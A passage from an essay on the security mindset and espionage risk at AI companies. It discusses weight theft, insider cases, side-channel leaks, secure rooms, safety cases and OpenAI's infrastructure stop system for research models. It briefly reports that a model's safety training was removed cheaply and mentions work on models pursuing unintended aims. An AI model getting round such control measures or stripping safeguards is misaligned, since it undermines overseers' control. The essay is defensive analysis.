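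NSA's historian credits this training with spreading a consistent view of operations security across the government. That was an improvement, because some peacetime survey teams had misunderstood the purpose of their work. But the published figures only count attendance, and officials who agree on the five steps may still be unable to find a leak.

In the foreword, the historian David Hatch wrote that the idea is probably as old as war but has to be "learned afresh by each generation", because staff change, opponents find new methods and success makes people complacent. The surveys also show that the lessons spread poorly. Teams elsewhere in the Pacific found the same kinds of weaknesses as in Vietnam. In South Korea, for instance, US Army staff widely distributed detailed, unclassified itineraries before important visitors arrived, and flight schedules for the visits hung in places such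 as officers' clubs up to two days ahead.

In Vietnam, NSA could listen for enemy alerts to see whether its advice had worked. In peacetime, trainers could instead test the course by giving similar exercises to officers who had taken it and officers who hadn't, while a separate team tried to predict each group's plans from what the team could observe. The same test would work for red team schools and for apprenticeships with experienced officers.

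### Explanations for the difficulty

Part of the skill may be tacit, meaning that people who have it can't fully explain what they do. This fits with what professionals told Schoenmakers and colleagues in interviews, that they noticed oddities automatically. But people can often explain what they do after noticing something. The dealership student described how a thief might learn a surname, and Conti and Caroland's students told the class how they had cheated. A teacher can pass on such methods easily, but it is harder to explain why one customer wonders about the attendant's question when most would just drive home.

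A lack of feedback is a more convincing explanation, especially for intelligence work. A chess player who overlooks a threat soon loses a piece, but staff at the US embassy in Moscow typed on bugged machines for years without any sign that something was wrong. Visible losses may also be too rare to learn from. If a bad habit has a 2 percent chance of causing a visible loss each year, about 55 percent of people who have it will never see one in a 30-year career (0.98³⁰).

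Courses can give students feedback by planting flaws for them to find or having them attack each other's systems. That should help with mistakes in software, which a teacher can demonstrate in minutes. It is much harder to give someone realistic practice at noticing that a colleague has become a spy, because real cases are rare and take years to develop.

Suspicion also conflicts with social norms. One reader of Schneier's essay found that when they pointed out poor security, people objected to their thinking like a criminal rather than to the poor security. Schneier replied to another reader that the security and criminal mindsets are very similar and differ in what people do with them.

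The cheating exam gives this explanation some support. Conti and Caroland found their students far more devious than they normally seemed, which suggests that the students already had the ability and needed permission to use it. The instructors had considered setting an impossible exam without telling students to cheat, but they thought this would be unfair and that most students would fail rather than cheat.

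Trust affected the instructors too. They knew that everyone in the room was cheating, yet they realised later that they wouldn't have stopped a student from going to the toilet. Similarly, Hanssen's colleagues at the FBI accepted his poor excuses. But social norms can't explain why most of the freelancers who heard nothing about security left passwords unprotected, since hashing a password doesn't violate any social norm.

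Trust also has advantages. A commenter on Kohno's blog called it the most economical way for people to interact, and thought it absurd to make suspicion an integral part of engineering. This overstates what Kohno wanted, because his students could notice a risk and decide to accept it, as the one at the dealership did. But a course that rewards students only for finding weaknesses may teach them to undervalue arrangements that work because nearly everyone is honest.

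Employers tend to reward people for building things that work. Another of Schneier's readers had worked for a company that controlled heating in public buildings. Anyone could phone its computer and connect without a password, and the reader warned that an intruder might blow up a school by tampering with its boiler. The reader already had the mindset, but the boss did nothing until the release of *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager dials into a military computer. The company then kept the modem off until an engineer phoned to ask for it to be switched on.

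Rewards can't be the whole explanation either, because higher pay didn't clearly make the freelancers' code more secure. A programmer who had founded a company said the problem was partly mental, and that he couldn't build things and think about breaking them on the same day without getting a headache. If many people are like this, teams could set aside separate days for attacking their own work.

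Skill may also depend on knowing a particular kind of system. *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course Around the OWASP Application Security Verification* (Elder, Shu and colleagues, 2021) summarises two studies of a contest in which student teams build a program, attack their rivals' programs and repair their own. Teams seemed to create vulnerabilities mainly because they lacked knowledge. The earlier study found that students who had taken an online security course did better, but in the later one the course apparently made no difference to whether they created vulnerabilities.

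Schools can't teach security the way they teach chemistry, because expertise is not enough. In an experiment by Braz and colleagues, most of the programmers who reviewed code with an unchecked quantity never found the flaw, though understanding it took no specialist knowledge.

People also attribute the difficulty to the lack of an agreed way to measure the mindset. Without one, bad teaching is harder to recognise, though the mindset itself is no harder to learn. A teacher who can't tell which students have improved won't know which exercises to drop, and may keep the ones that students enjoy. The common belief that the mindset is hard to teach therefore rests mostly on teachers' impressions.

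### Innate or learned

Schneier wondered how much of the mindset was innate, but ended his essay by saying that anyone could practise it by looking at the world from an attacker's perspective. *Security Mindset Fundamentals and Second Language Learning* reports that scholars have debated whether teachers can teach the mindset or only foster it. The article proposes introducing it in ordinary foreign-language lessons, which could reach millions of American schoolchildren who will never take a computing course.

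Some people do seem to start early. At 15, the reader who warned about the boilers wrote a program that imitated a dropped connection and a login screen, and used it to collect other users' passwords. But a child who spends hours playing with computers gets a lot of practice, so such stories don't show whether the skill comes from talent or experience.

The courses don't settle the question because most of their students chose to be there. Kohno's course was optional, so it probably attracted people who already liked finding flaws. A better test would randomly assign students to a course or a waiting list, then test both groups before the course and again a year later, using a task that didn't mention security. Even if the course clearly helped, talent could still matter. Schneier and Kohno could both be right if a course improved everyone's score by the same amount, because the students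 who started ahead would still finish ahead.

### The case for routines

A sceptic could reply that most organisations don't need to solve this problem. Many attacks exploit well-known mistakes, and programmers who use safe tools and follow a good checklist will avoid many of those mistakes even if they can't think like an attacker. For example, the student who couldn't explain hashing still used a toolkit's built-in password protection.

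Elder and colleagues organised a graduate course at North Carolina State University around such a checklist, the Application Security Verification Standard. One of its items limits each account to 100 failed logins an hour. Over 30 days, that allows an attacker 72,000 guesses at one account's password, which is enough to find a very common password but nowhere near enough to find a good one. A programmer can apply the limit without thinking about who might be guessing.

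The students spent a term testing OpenMRS, a medical records system in real use, and many of their tests had to match an item on the list. For the final exercise, each had three hours to look for vulnerabilities without a plan. The researchers analysed the results of 63 students, most of whom had little or no experience of security. Together they found 191 different vulnerabilities of 28 types. Each student found an average of 2.4 an hour, a higher rate than with automated tools or planned tests.

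This measures flaw-finding directly, so it is better evidence of skill than a satisfaction survey. It isn't strong evidence for the checklist, though, because the researchers had no comparison group and the students already knew OpenMRS well. Eighty of the 191 vulnerabilities were also cross-site scripting, a well-known type of flaw that lets an attacker run their own code in a web page. The students may have become good at recognising textbook flaws, which is useful in a hospital but isn't quite the habit Schneier described.

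Students also sometimes applied items they didn't understand. One item requires at least 64 bits of entropy in a session token, the random string that keeps a user logged in. Many students wrote tests for this, but most measured the entropy incorrectly.

Routines still have a big advantage over courses because they reach people who would never sign up for one. A few people with the mindset might be enough to choose a company's tools and write its checklists, and everyone else could benefit from their work. Those few would have to keep looking for attacks that the checklists don't cover, and the company would have to listen to them.

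The approach works less well against an opponent who watches what people do. The South Korean troops who hunted infiltrators could have followed a checklist perfectly every week and still missed anyone who had worked out their schedule.

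## What has been seen at AI companies

An AI company has to expect opponents who watch its staff as well as those who probe its software. The public evidence on how AI companies cope consists of a few incidents, second-hand accounts of what employees think, and outsiders' attempts to work out the companies' plans from open data.

### What a hostile service would want

The most obvious target is an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company watching. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much once someone has stolen it. Jeffrey Ladish, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), said his research group had removed the safety training from an earlier model, Llama 2, for a few hundred dollars. Ladish used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit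 that studies how people could misuse AI.

A rival might gain nearly as much from learning how a company trains its models as from stealing the weights, and training methods are harder to guard. Suppose a model has a trillion weights that take up one byte each. An hour of conversation at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or about 54 kilobytes of text, so the weights are more than 18 million times as large. A company could notice that much data leaving its network, but it has little chance of noticing that someone has remembered a sentence about a better training method.

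A company's release plans and what it has told governments are valuable too. So are the flaws that its models find in other people's software. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in 2026, it described a large number of zero-days the model had discovered, meaning flaws that the software's makers didn't yet know about. A thief could use a list of these flaws until the makers fixed them. A secret weakness in a cipher might stay useful for longer, because an opponent who has recorded old messages can still read them after everyone has switched to a new cipher.

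Personnel records can help an intelligence service decide whom to approach. Ladish described how Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, which held security-clearance forms that ask about debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts. The CIA kept its records in a different database, but some of its officers were posing as diplomats. According to Ladish, the Chinese could identify them by looking for State Department officials who should have had a record in the stolen files but didn't. Protecting the CIA's own database did nothing to hide this indicator.

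### Five levels of security

RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed five security levels for AI companies, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The table follows Ladish's description.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals making random attempts | An amateur trying common passwords |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attackers | Ransomware gangs and mass phishing |
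| 3 | Fairly well-resourced groups that don't work for a state | Lapsus$, a hacking group |
| 4 | States making a moderate effort | A less capable state, or a leading one with more important targets |
| 5 | Leading states making a determined effort | A top intelligence service that gives the company high priority |

Each level is in effect a short threat model. The levels don't correspond neatly to technical difficulty, because a resourceful attacker may choose a simple method. Lapsus$, which Ladish described as not far from a group of teenagers, stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chip designer Nvidia. It first got in by tricking people, without advanced hacking tools.

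In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. He thought they needed level 5, since it was realistic to expect the most capable states to target them. His guess was informed but not based on an inspection, and it is a poor guide to the companies' security in late 2026. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by the time he spoke. Attackers have also improved, partly because they can use AI.

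A company can have weak security even if its staff have the security mindset. Ladish cited RAND's suggestion that some of the research needed for level 5 could take five years, and guessed that reaching it would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent this much could fall behind rivals that didn't, so managers who understand the danger might still decide not to pay, much as some freelance programmers left out password protection unless the client offered extra.

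### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port. On 9 October, the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. OpenAI dismissed him, and he has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications.

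ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint, which alleges that cameras recorded Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. He had also used a productivity tool to ask about the company's addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. The conference room had no camera until OpenAI added one after finding the device. That camera allegedly recorded him going in and checking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that he left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room.

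OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and trace it to an employee. It had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. But prosecutors say company leaders used the room to discuss proprietary research and strategy, sometimes with government officials. A recorder could capture much of those discussions without any access to the weights.

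Prosecutors have also pointed to Alfozan's links with Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). They say he was in frequent contact with a member of the royal family who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture. He allegedly replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. He had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. His wife and baby left the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought.

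The defence explains the facts differently. Alfozan's lawyers say he bought his family's tickets more than two weeks before a recorder was allegedly installed, and planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the US for 15 years and had a citizenship interview the following month. The Chinese news report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that, according to the defence, the military official is his wife's brother-in-law and she left because of a visa problem. *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the arrest surprised Alfozan's lawyer.

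The flights don't help much in choosing between these accounts. Someone planning to escape might buy a one-way ticket, but so might a new father who hasn't decided when to come back. The alleged camera footage is more useful, though it mainly concerns who planted the device and not whether that person was working for anyone.

Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage. On 24 November, a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reported that another judge had set the trial for 20 January 2027 and was worried that the defence wasn't getting all the evidence it should. The maximum sentence is five years.

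The recorder resembles the typewriter bugs in Moscow, whoever planted it, because it could capture words before anyone encrypted them. OpenAI's response also went beyond conventional cybersecurity, because putting a camera in the room to see who checks behind the television is a counterintelligence technique.

A well-funded attacker might not have needed to enter the room. Ladish described a hacking tool from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells to governments, which could take over an iPhone by sending it a message. The owner didn't have to click on anything, and the phone deleted the message. The attacker could then use the phone to record sound and video. Even a thorough search of the room for bugs would not protect a meeting if an executive brought in a phone hacked this way.

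### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's defunct cost-cutting office DOGE, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in administrative and sales software made by other companies. According to Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

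Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of internal information. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had blocked the access the same day. It also said that the weights, source code and users' conversations with Claude were safe, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications.

The two companies mostly disagree about how much the exposed information matters. If the aim is to protect the weights, Anthropic's defences worked where they were needed most. But the information might still help an intelligence officer find someone to recruit, because salary records show who earns less than their colleagues and chat messages may show who is angry with a manager. This does not mean that Cathedral gave the information to a hostile service, and Anthropic said it had no evidence that anyone else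 had exploited the flaws.

That last assurance depends on how good Anthropic's records are. Its monitoring detected only part of Cathedral's activity at the time, so Anthropic could have missed a quieter intruder unless the systems kept logs that staff could check afterwards.

Other companies' software is a common weak point. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting such software to corporate systems a huge problem for everyone. Ladish gave the older example of the F-35 fighter, whose plans the US government had every reason to protect. Chinese hackers broke into less secure contractors and used that access to reach others.

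### Files taken from Google

The best-known prosecution of an AI worker is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google. A federal grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The indictment alleged that he moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working for two technology companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

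Ding was an insider, so keeping strangers off Google's network wouldn't have stopped him. Conventional cybersecurity can still help, for example by limiting which files an engineer can open or by raising an alarm when someone copies many of them to a personal account. But only somebody who knew about his other jobs could have seen why the copying was especially worrying. In Hanssen's case, the FBI had similar pieces of information and failed to put them together.

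### What staff reportedly think

Incidents show little about how AI developers think about spies from day to day. The most vivid account comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies and investigated security at leading AI companies in coordination with the State Department. Its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, described their findings to The Washington Times (2024). They had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies, but wouldn't say which company had which problem.

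Jeremie Harris said that staff took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work. Edouard Harris said that a security official told an AI worker their company wasn't concerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled its work. The brothers were baffled that anyone would expect a thief to reveal a stolen model on a public leaderboard.

If the official really said this, it was bad reasoning. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that someone has stolen a company's work, and that only one thief in five would release anything recognisable. Seeing no copies should then lower the estimate to just about 26 percent. Soviet intelligence read typed American documents for eight years without publishing any of them.

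However, this story reached the newspaper third-hand. An insider told Edouard Harris about a conversation between two other people, and readers can't check what the official meant or whether colleagues agreed. The brothers were also arguing for a position. Edouard Harris said other countries were stealing American AI work "on a routine basis", which is a much stronger claim than an anecdote about a complacent official can support.

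Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. In 2023, it had told lawmakers that it was rethinking what to publish because of how China might use the work. The State Department said Gladstone AI's assessment didn't represent the government's views. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't comment.

These accounts are best treated as history. Evidence from the 2026 incidents is newer and more mixed. OpenAI's staff found a hidden recorder within days, which would be surprising if they never thought about spies. But someone had managed to plant it in a room reserved for executives, which had no camera. Neither fact shows what an ordinary engineer would notice without being told to look.

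### Clues to release plans

AI companies also reveal information through ordinary activity, as the US Air Force did with its flight plans. In *Predicting AI Releases Through Side Channels* (January 2025), Reworr of Palisade Research tested whether an outsider could tell when OpenAI was about to release a model. OpenAI gives its red team access to a new model a few weeks before launch, and Reworr guessed that the testers would be too busy during those weeks to post much on Twitter.

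OpenAI named testers in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, which made it easy to find out whom to watch. Reworr took about 30 names from these cards, collected the testers' posts and compared them with known release dates. The testers posted slightly less before launches, but the dip was too weak to be reliable.

A real pattern could be hard to use. Suppose 30 testers each post twice a week on average, and 10 percent less in the week before a release. Their expected weekly total would drop from 60 to 54, but chance alone typically moves a total of that size by about 8 (√60). Over the weeks before 25 past releases, the expected total would drop from 1,500 to 1,350, while chance would typically move it by only about 39. Someone who tracked all 25 releases could therefore establish that the dip existed and still be unable to tell from one quiet week that a release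 was coming.

Even this is optimistic, since it assumes the testers' habits are independent. A public holiday or conference could keep many of them off Twitter at once. The watcher would do better to combine the dip with other clues, and Reworr suggested looking for changes in hiring and in the code that employees post publicly. One reader compared the idea to the "Pizza Meter", which supposedly reveals a crisis at the Pentagon, but had found little reliable information about whether it works.

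A release date is a fairly minor secret, and naming testers lets the public see who checked a model, so OpenAI could reasonably decide not to hide the names. The same method would be more worrying if it revealed, say, which researchers had stopped publishing because they had moved to a secret project.

Researchers' private conversations may be easier to get than their employers' files. Many people who work on AI safety use the web forum LessWrong. The day after Anthropic announced Mythos in 2026, one of the forum's administrators wrote in *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* that the site's small team makes choices that "marginally favor speed over security", and asked users not to keep highly sensitive information in drafts or private messages. The site also stores users' votes and the posts they have read.

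The administrator thought LessWrong wasn't a high-value target, because criminals mostly want login details and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets or paid AI services. That seems right about criminals, but a foreign intelligence service might care more about which AI researchers had unpublished drafts about leaving their employer. The administrator acknowledged in a footnote that the post's general security advice didn't cover people with sensitive corporate secrets, and that its likely readers included employees of AI companies.

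Some readers thought the post was too complacent. One suggested emailing users a copy of their old messages and then deleting them from the site. Another replied that this would be annoying, and put the chance of someone broadcasting users' messages at under 5 percent. An intelligence service would usually have no reason to broadcast them, so this estimate is weak evidence about the chance that one would read them.

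The administrator's candour is useful because AI researchers who read the warning can keep secrets off the site, which is easier than having a small team resist a foreign state. Like Coral in Yudkowsky's dialogue, the administrator made explicit an assumption that users might otherwise have made without noticing, that private messages are secure.

### Which kind of defence would have mattered

The table sorts these cases by what might have prevented or limited the damage. It assumes the allegations about OpenAI and Google are true, but only to compare the defences.

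| Case | Access control | Operations security | Counterintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder at OpenAI | Yes, by keeping unauthorised staff out of the room | Somewhat, by moving sensitive meetings between rooms | Yes, by searching for bugs and noticing repeated visits |
| Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic | Yes, by limiting what outside software could reach | Somewhat, by keeping sensitive remarks out of transcripts and chat | Little, except in judging how a spy could use the data |
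| Files taken from Google | Partly, by restricting and flagging copies | Little | Yes, by connecting the copying with undisclosed jobs |
| Testers' posts on Twitter | No | Yes, by withholding names or scheduling tests differently | Little |
| Private messages on LessWrong | Partly, but only the site can improve it | Yes, by keeping secrets off the site | Somewhat, by warning staff that strangers may use them to choose recruits |

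Access control would have helped in most of these cases, which supports the security professionals who say companies should get the basics right before worrying about spies. The Twitter posts are an exception, since the testers published them on purpose. But those posts did the least harm, and Reworr couldn't make a useful prediction from them.

The OpenAI case shows that the categories can be hard to separate. Keeping people out of a room is access control, but somebody has to realise that the room needs it. A designer who thinks of attackers only as hackers may protect the model weights elaborately and give little thought to a television with a spare USB port.

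Alfozan's alleged questions about rooms and calendars would also have been hard to notice. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and in a typical month 1 percent of them ask an unusual number of such questions. An alarm would flag 50 people, nearly all of them probably organising events. Suppose also that 2 percent of employees are repeatedly seen near restricted rooms for innocent reasons. If the two habits are unrelated, only about one innocent person a month will do both. The company should still investigate discreetly, because that person may have an ordinary reason for both, such as booking the executives' lunches.

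### Espionage that nobody has found

All the incidents became public because someone discovered them or, in Cathedral's case, announced them, so they are a poor sample of what happens at AI companies. They would not include a spy who copied a training method from memory, or one who removed a recorder before anyone looked behind the television.

Ladish said that most attacks by states are never detected. He based this on leaked records of the NSA's targets, most of which don't appear in public disclosures of attacks. This suggests that the public record is very incomplete, but it doesn't mean the undisclosed attacks went undetected. Some targets may have found an intruder and kept quiet, and the NSA may have failed to get into others.

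Estimating the total number of spying operations from the known cases requires knowing how often companies catch spies. One public case suggests about one operation if companies detect nine in ten, but about ten operations if they detect one in ten. An AI company could learn something about its own detection rate by having a trusted team plant harmless recorders and counting how many the staff find, though a foreign intelligence service might hide its recorders better.

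## How the mindset might be cultivated in AI developers

If the staff of an AI company found only one in ten planted recorders, its managers could try to get more of them to think of looking behind the television. Or they could change the company's procedures, for example by having someone search the room before every important meeting, so that security depends less on anybody being suspicious. Procedures are easier to introduce and to check, and most proposals for AI companies rely on them.

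### Secure rooms and sensitivity labels

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish (2024), in *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, suggested borrowing practices from fields such as nuclear energy and construction. They began with two leaks. Mistral, a French AI company, shared a full model with a few other companies, and an employee of one reportedly leaked it in January 2024. Meta planned to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but a copy appeared on the web forum 4chan a week after the announcement.

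A company could avoid such leaks by keeping the weights to itself and letting outsiders do nothing but send the model questions. Volkov and colleagues thought this was too restrictive for a good safety audit. Auditors who can't see inside a model have to look for dangerous behaviour largely by trial and error, and they can barely study how its internal calculations produce its answers.

Auditors could examine an AI model's weights freely, but take nothing out, if they worked in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), the kind of room where US officials read classified intelligence. Visitors hand over their phones, the walls block sound and radio signals, and guards and regular inspections make it hard to leave a device behind. A cheaper alternative is a laptop with no USB port or printer connection that only displays what is happening on the company's own computers.

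Both measures work because weights are so large. Suppose an auditor smuggles in a camera and photographs the screen every five seconds, capturing 5 kilobytes each time. Copying a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take about 2.2 years of nonstop photography. But a description of a training method might fit in one photograph, or be short enough for the auditor to memorize.

Volkov and colleagues believed that secure rooms could easily be worth the money, but they left the cost analysis for later. They didn't know whether the inconvenience would reduce auditors' productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of ten. A one-month audit would take about five and a half weeks in the first case and ten months in the second, by which time the company might have replaced the model. A later review of their post reported anecdotally that US defence policy staff assume AI developers will use such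 rooms at some point. AI companies have said little in public about whether they already do.

Compartmentation is another borrowed practice. In January 2026, a forum commenter called luiscosio described helping to develop "sensitivity levels" for AI companies. The company labels its weights, training data, tests and other assets according to how much harm they could do. The label determines who can use an asset, where it can run, what the system logs and whether two people have to approve. When two people have to approve, a thief needs either an accomplice or a colleague who approves requests without reading them.

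Like classification stamps, labels don't cover indicators such as a researcher suddenly ceasing to publish. They can also hide problems from honest staff. A safety researcher who isn't allowed to read about a new training method can't point out that it will make the model harder to monitor.

Staff can follow all these rules without acquiring a security mindset. For example, someone might hand in their phone at the door every morning for years and still explain the new training method to a stranger in a bar.

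### Counterintelligence officers among scientists

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, puts more effort into its people. *Spies among us* (Grant, 2021), an article in the laboratory's own magazine, describes its Office of Counterintelligence. Most of the office's officers and analysts came from the FBI, the CIA or other intelligence agencies, and its director had spent 23 years at the FBI. They help arrange visits by foreign scientists, and the laboratory trains every employee to notice signs that a colleague may be misusing their access.

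The office also warns staff about the "bump", a meeting that a foreign intelligence officer stages to look accidental. It might happen in a queue at Starbucks or at a conference, and begin with a remark about the target's sweatshirt. The officer's only aim is to get a second meeting, so the office tells travellers to watch for strangers who leave them with a reason to talk again. Staff may not wear their badges outside the laboratory, and the office discourages clothing with its logo on trips.

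The description also fits many innocent conversations. Suppose 2,000 AI researchers each have ten such encounters a year, and 20 of the 20,000 are bumps. A researcher who suspected every friendly stranger would be wrong 999 times in 1,000. But if staff report these encounters to one office, that office can notice when one stranger has met four people from the same secret project.

Grant gives an example of how hard it can be to persuade people. A Los Alamos scientist was friends for years with a scientist from a country that the US Energy Department considers a particular security risk. Staff have to report such friendships, so the office knew about this one and discovered that the friend had ties to an intelligence service. The Los Alamos scientist repeatedly dismissed the office's warnings. Then the friend asked about classified information that had only a military use, and the friendship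 ended.

The reporting rule evidently worked, but the warnings didn't change the scientist's mind until the friend asked an incriminating question. An AI researcher may never hear such a question, because most questions about training methods could come from someone with an ordinary commercial or academic interest. Grant also gives no figures for how many approaches the staff report or miss, so the article doesn't show how well the office works overall.

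An AI company could set up a similar office or hire former intelligence officers for other jobs. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, to its board in 2024, but there is little public evidence of AI companies placing counterintelligence officers among their researchers. Such officers would know how spies recruit people, but they might not know which remarks about a training run would be valuable to a spy. They would probably do best in mixed teams, like those that surveyed the air raids in Vietnam. They could still miss a spy, as the FBI's own spy-catchers missed Hanssen.

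Some people would add much stricter vetting. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of a secret project. But vetting can miss spies. The FBI checked the backgrounds of the Manhattan Project's workers, who numbered nearly 129,000 at its peak, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. A standard US government check can also take months or years, during which an AI company may release several models.

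Acted-out exercises would be cheaper. One researcher could play an intelligence officer and use a file of a colleague's public posts to plan a meeting that seems accidental. The colleague would respond naturally, and then they could swap roles. The main support for this idea is that people in Green and Armstrong's research predicted decisions in conflicts much better by acting the conflicts out than by thinking on their own about the other side. That research didn't test whether people became more alert afterwards.

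A company could test whether the exercise increases reporting by giving it to a random half of its volunteers. Months later, testers could stage a harmless bump (a planned encounter that looks accidental) with every volunteer and count how many in each group reported it. If 10 percent of the untrained staff and 30 percent of the trained staff reported it, about 60 people in each group would give the company an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The company should get everyone's consent to occasional tests beforehand, because staff who feel tricked may stop reporting anything.

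### Requiring an argument for safety

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aerospace, nuclear and car industries have long used safety cases. They resemble the positive argument Yudkowsky wants from the designer of a secure system. Besides listing the flaws it has fixed, a team has to explain why the remaining ones are unlikely to do serious harm.

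OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so its documentation doesn't yet have to meet the standard of a nuclear plant's.

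卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's review of training runs should work. After the training team makes its argument, a member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in it and separately estimates the risk. The training team must reply. The chief scientist and senior research and safety leaders then review the argument, and any of them can veto the run. OpenAI also wants safety to count in the performance reviews of those in charge. It was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

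The dissent report makes adversarial thinking somebody's job, so the company doesn't have to hope that a naturally suspicious person will speak up. It also gives its writer permission to be difficult, as the cheating exam did for Conti and Caroland's students. But the writer works for the same company and may share the team's assumptions or worry about annoying a future boss. If 20 dissent reports in a row change nothing, the company should wonder whether people are treating them as a formality.

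OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Each review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

Several of the safeguards remove assumptions about people. OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system acts on the underlying infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. The output also stops if the central system fails. In September, staff had begun checking an alert about a model within minutes but had taken about two and a half hours to stop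 its work.

These measures mainly protect against the model itself and people who misuse it. Isolating the training computers should also make the weights harder to steal, but people reviewing the model might never consider who has been asking its developers questions at conferences. To cover spies, a safety case would need further claims, such as that no single employee can copy the weights, and evidence from people who have tried to copy them.

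Writing a safety case may also change how people think. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* comes from a team that had worked for more than two years on arguments that a model won't pursue aims its developers didn't intend, partly through exercises about hypothetical models. When the team wrote a case about a real model, covering nine ways it might cause harm, the deployment revealed important constraints, and the team had to work out details of the security infrastructure. This is one team's impression, but it resembles the experience of the Czech students who found out they had misunderstood an attack only when they had to build it.

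### A team surveys itself

No leading AI company appears to have published an OPSEC survey of its routines, though the method used in Vietnam would transfer fairly easily. In a hypothetical case, a company with 3,000 employees is about to train a new model. The team has discovered that the model learns mathematics much faster if experts mark the first wrong step in each long proof instead of grading only the final answer.

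The team decides that its critical information is this method and the date training will start. It considers two adversaries. A foreign intelligence service wants the method and can read anything public, approach contractors and befriend staff. A commercial rival mostly wants the date, so that it can release its own model first.

The surveyors are a researcher, a recruiter, the office manager, someone who buys computing power, and an outsider who doesn't know the method. They follow the project from its first budget request and write down what other people could see.

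| When | What someone could see | What it suggests | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | A contractor's public advert for mathematicians to "mark the first wrong step" | The method | Advertise for mathematicians and explain the task after they sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Two months before | Calendar entries, open to all 3,000 employees, that name the project and its deadlines | The date | Show them only to the 60 people who need them |
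| One month before | Five team members withdrawing from the same conference | The date | Settle conference travel before choosing the date |
| First day | A sharp rise in the data centre's use of electricity | The date | Run other work beforehand so that the rise is gradual |

The advert is the most serious leak because it reveals the method by itself. The contractor wrote it without knowing that the wording was sensitive, and the researchers had never seen it.

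Next, the team compares benefits with costs. Suppose losing the method would cost the company $50 million, and a vaguer advert would cut the chance of losing it from 10 percent to 4 percent. The expected saving is $3 million (0.06 × $50 million). If the vaguer advert slows hiring at a cost of $200,000, it is clearly worthwhile.

Hiding the rise in electricity use, by contrast, may not be worth the money. Suppose that a leak of the date would cost $1 million and that the extra computing work would cut the chance of a leak from 60 percent to 20 percent. That reduces the expected loss by $400,000, but the computing costs $5 million, so the team accepts the risk. All these figures are guesses, but they would have to be off by a factor of more than ten to change either decision.

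Finally, a second outsider spends a week trying to find out the method and the date. If she finds the old advert in a web archive, the countermeasure came too late, and the team should assume that rivals know the method.

The team may be tempted to add the results of tests for dangerous abilities to its critical information as a third item. Rivals might learn something from these results, but evaluators and governments may need to see them. People who want good publicity can easily persuade themselves that an embarrassing fact is a sensitive one, so someone outside the team should be able to challenge the list.

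### What AI models can take over

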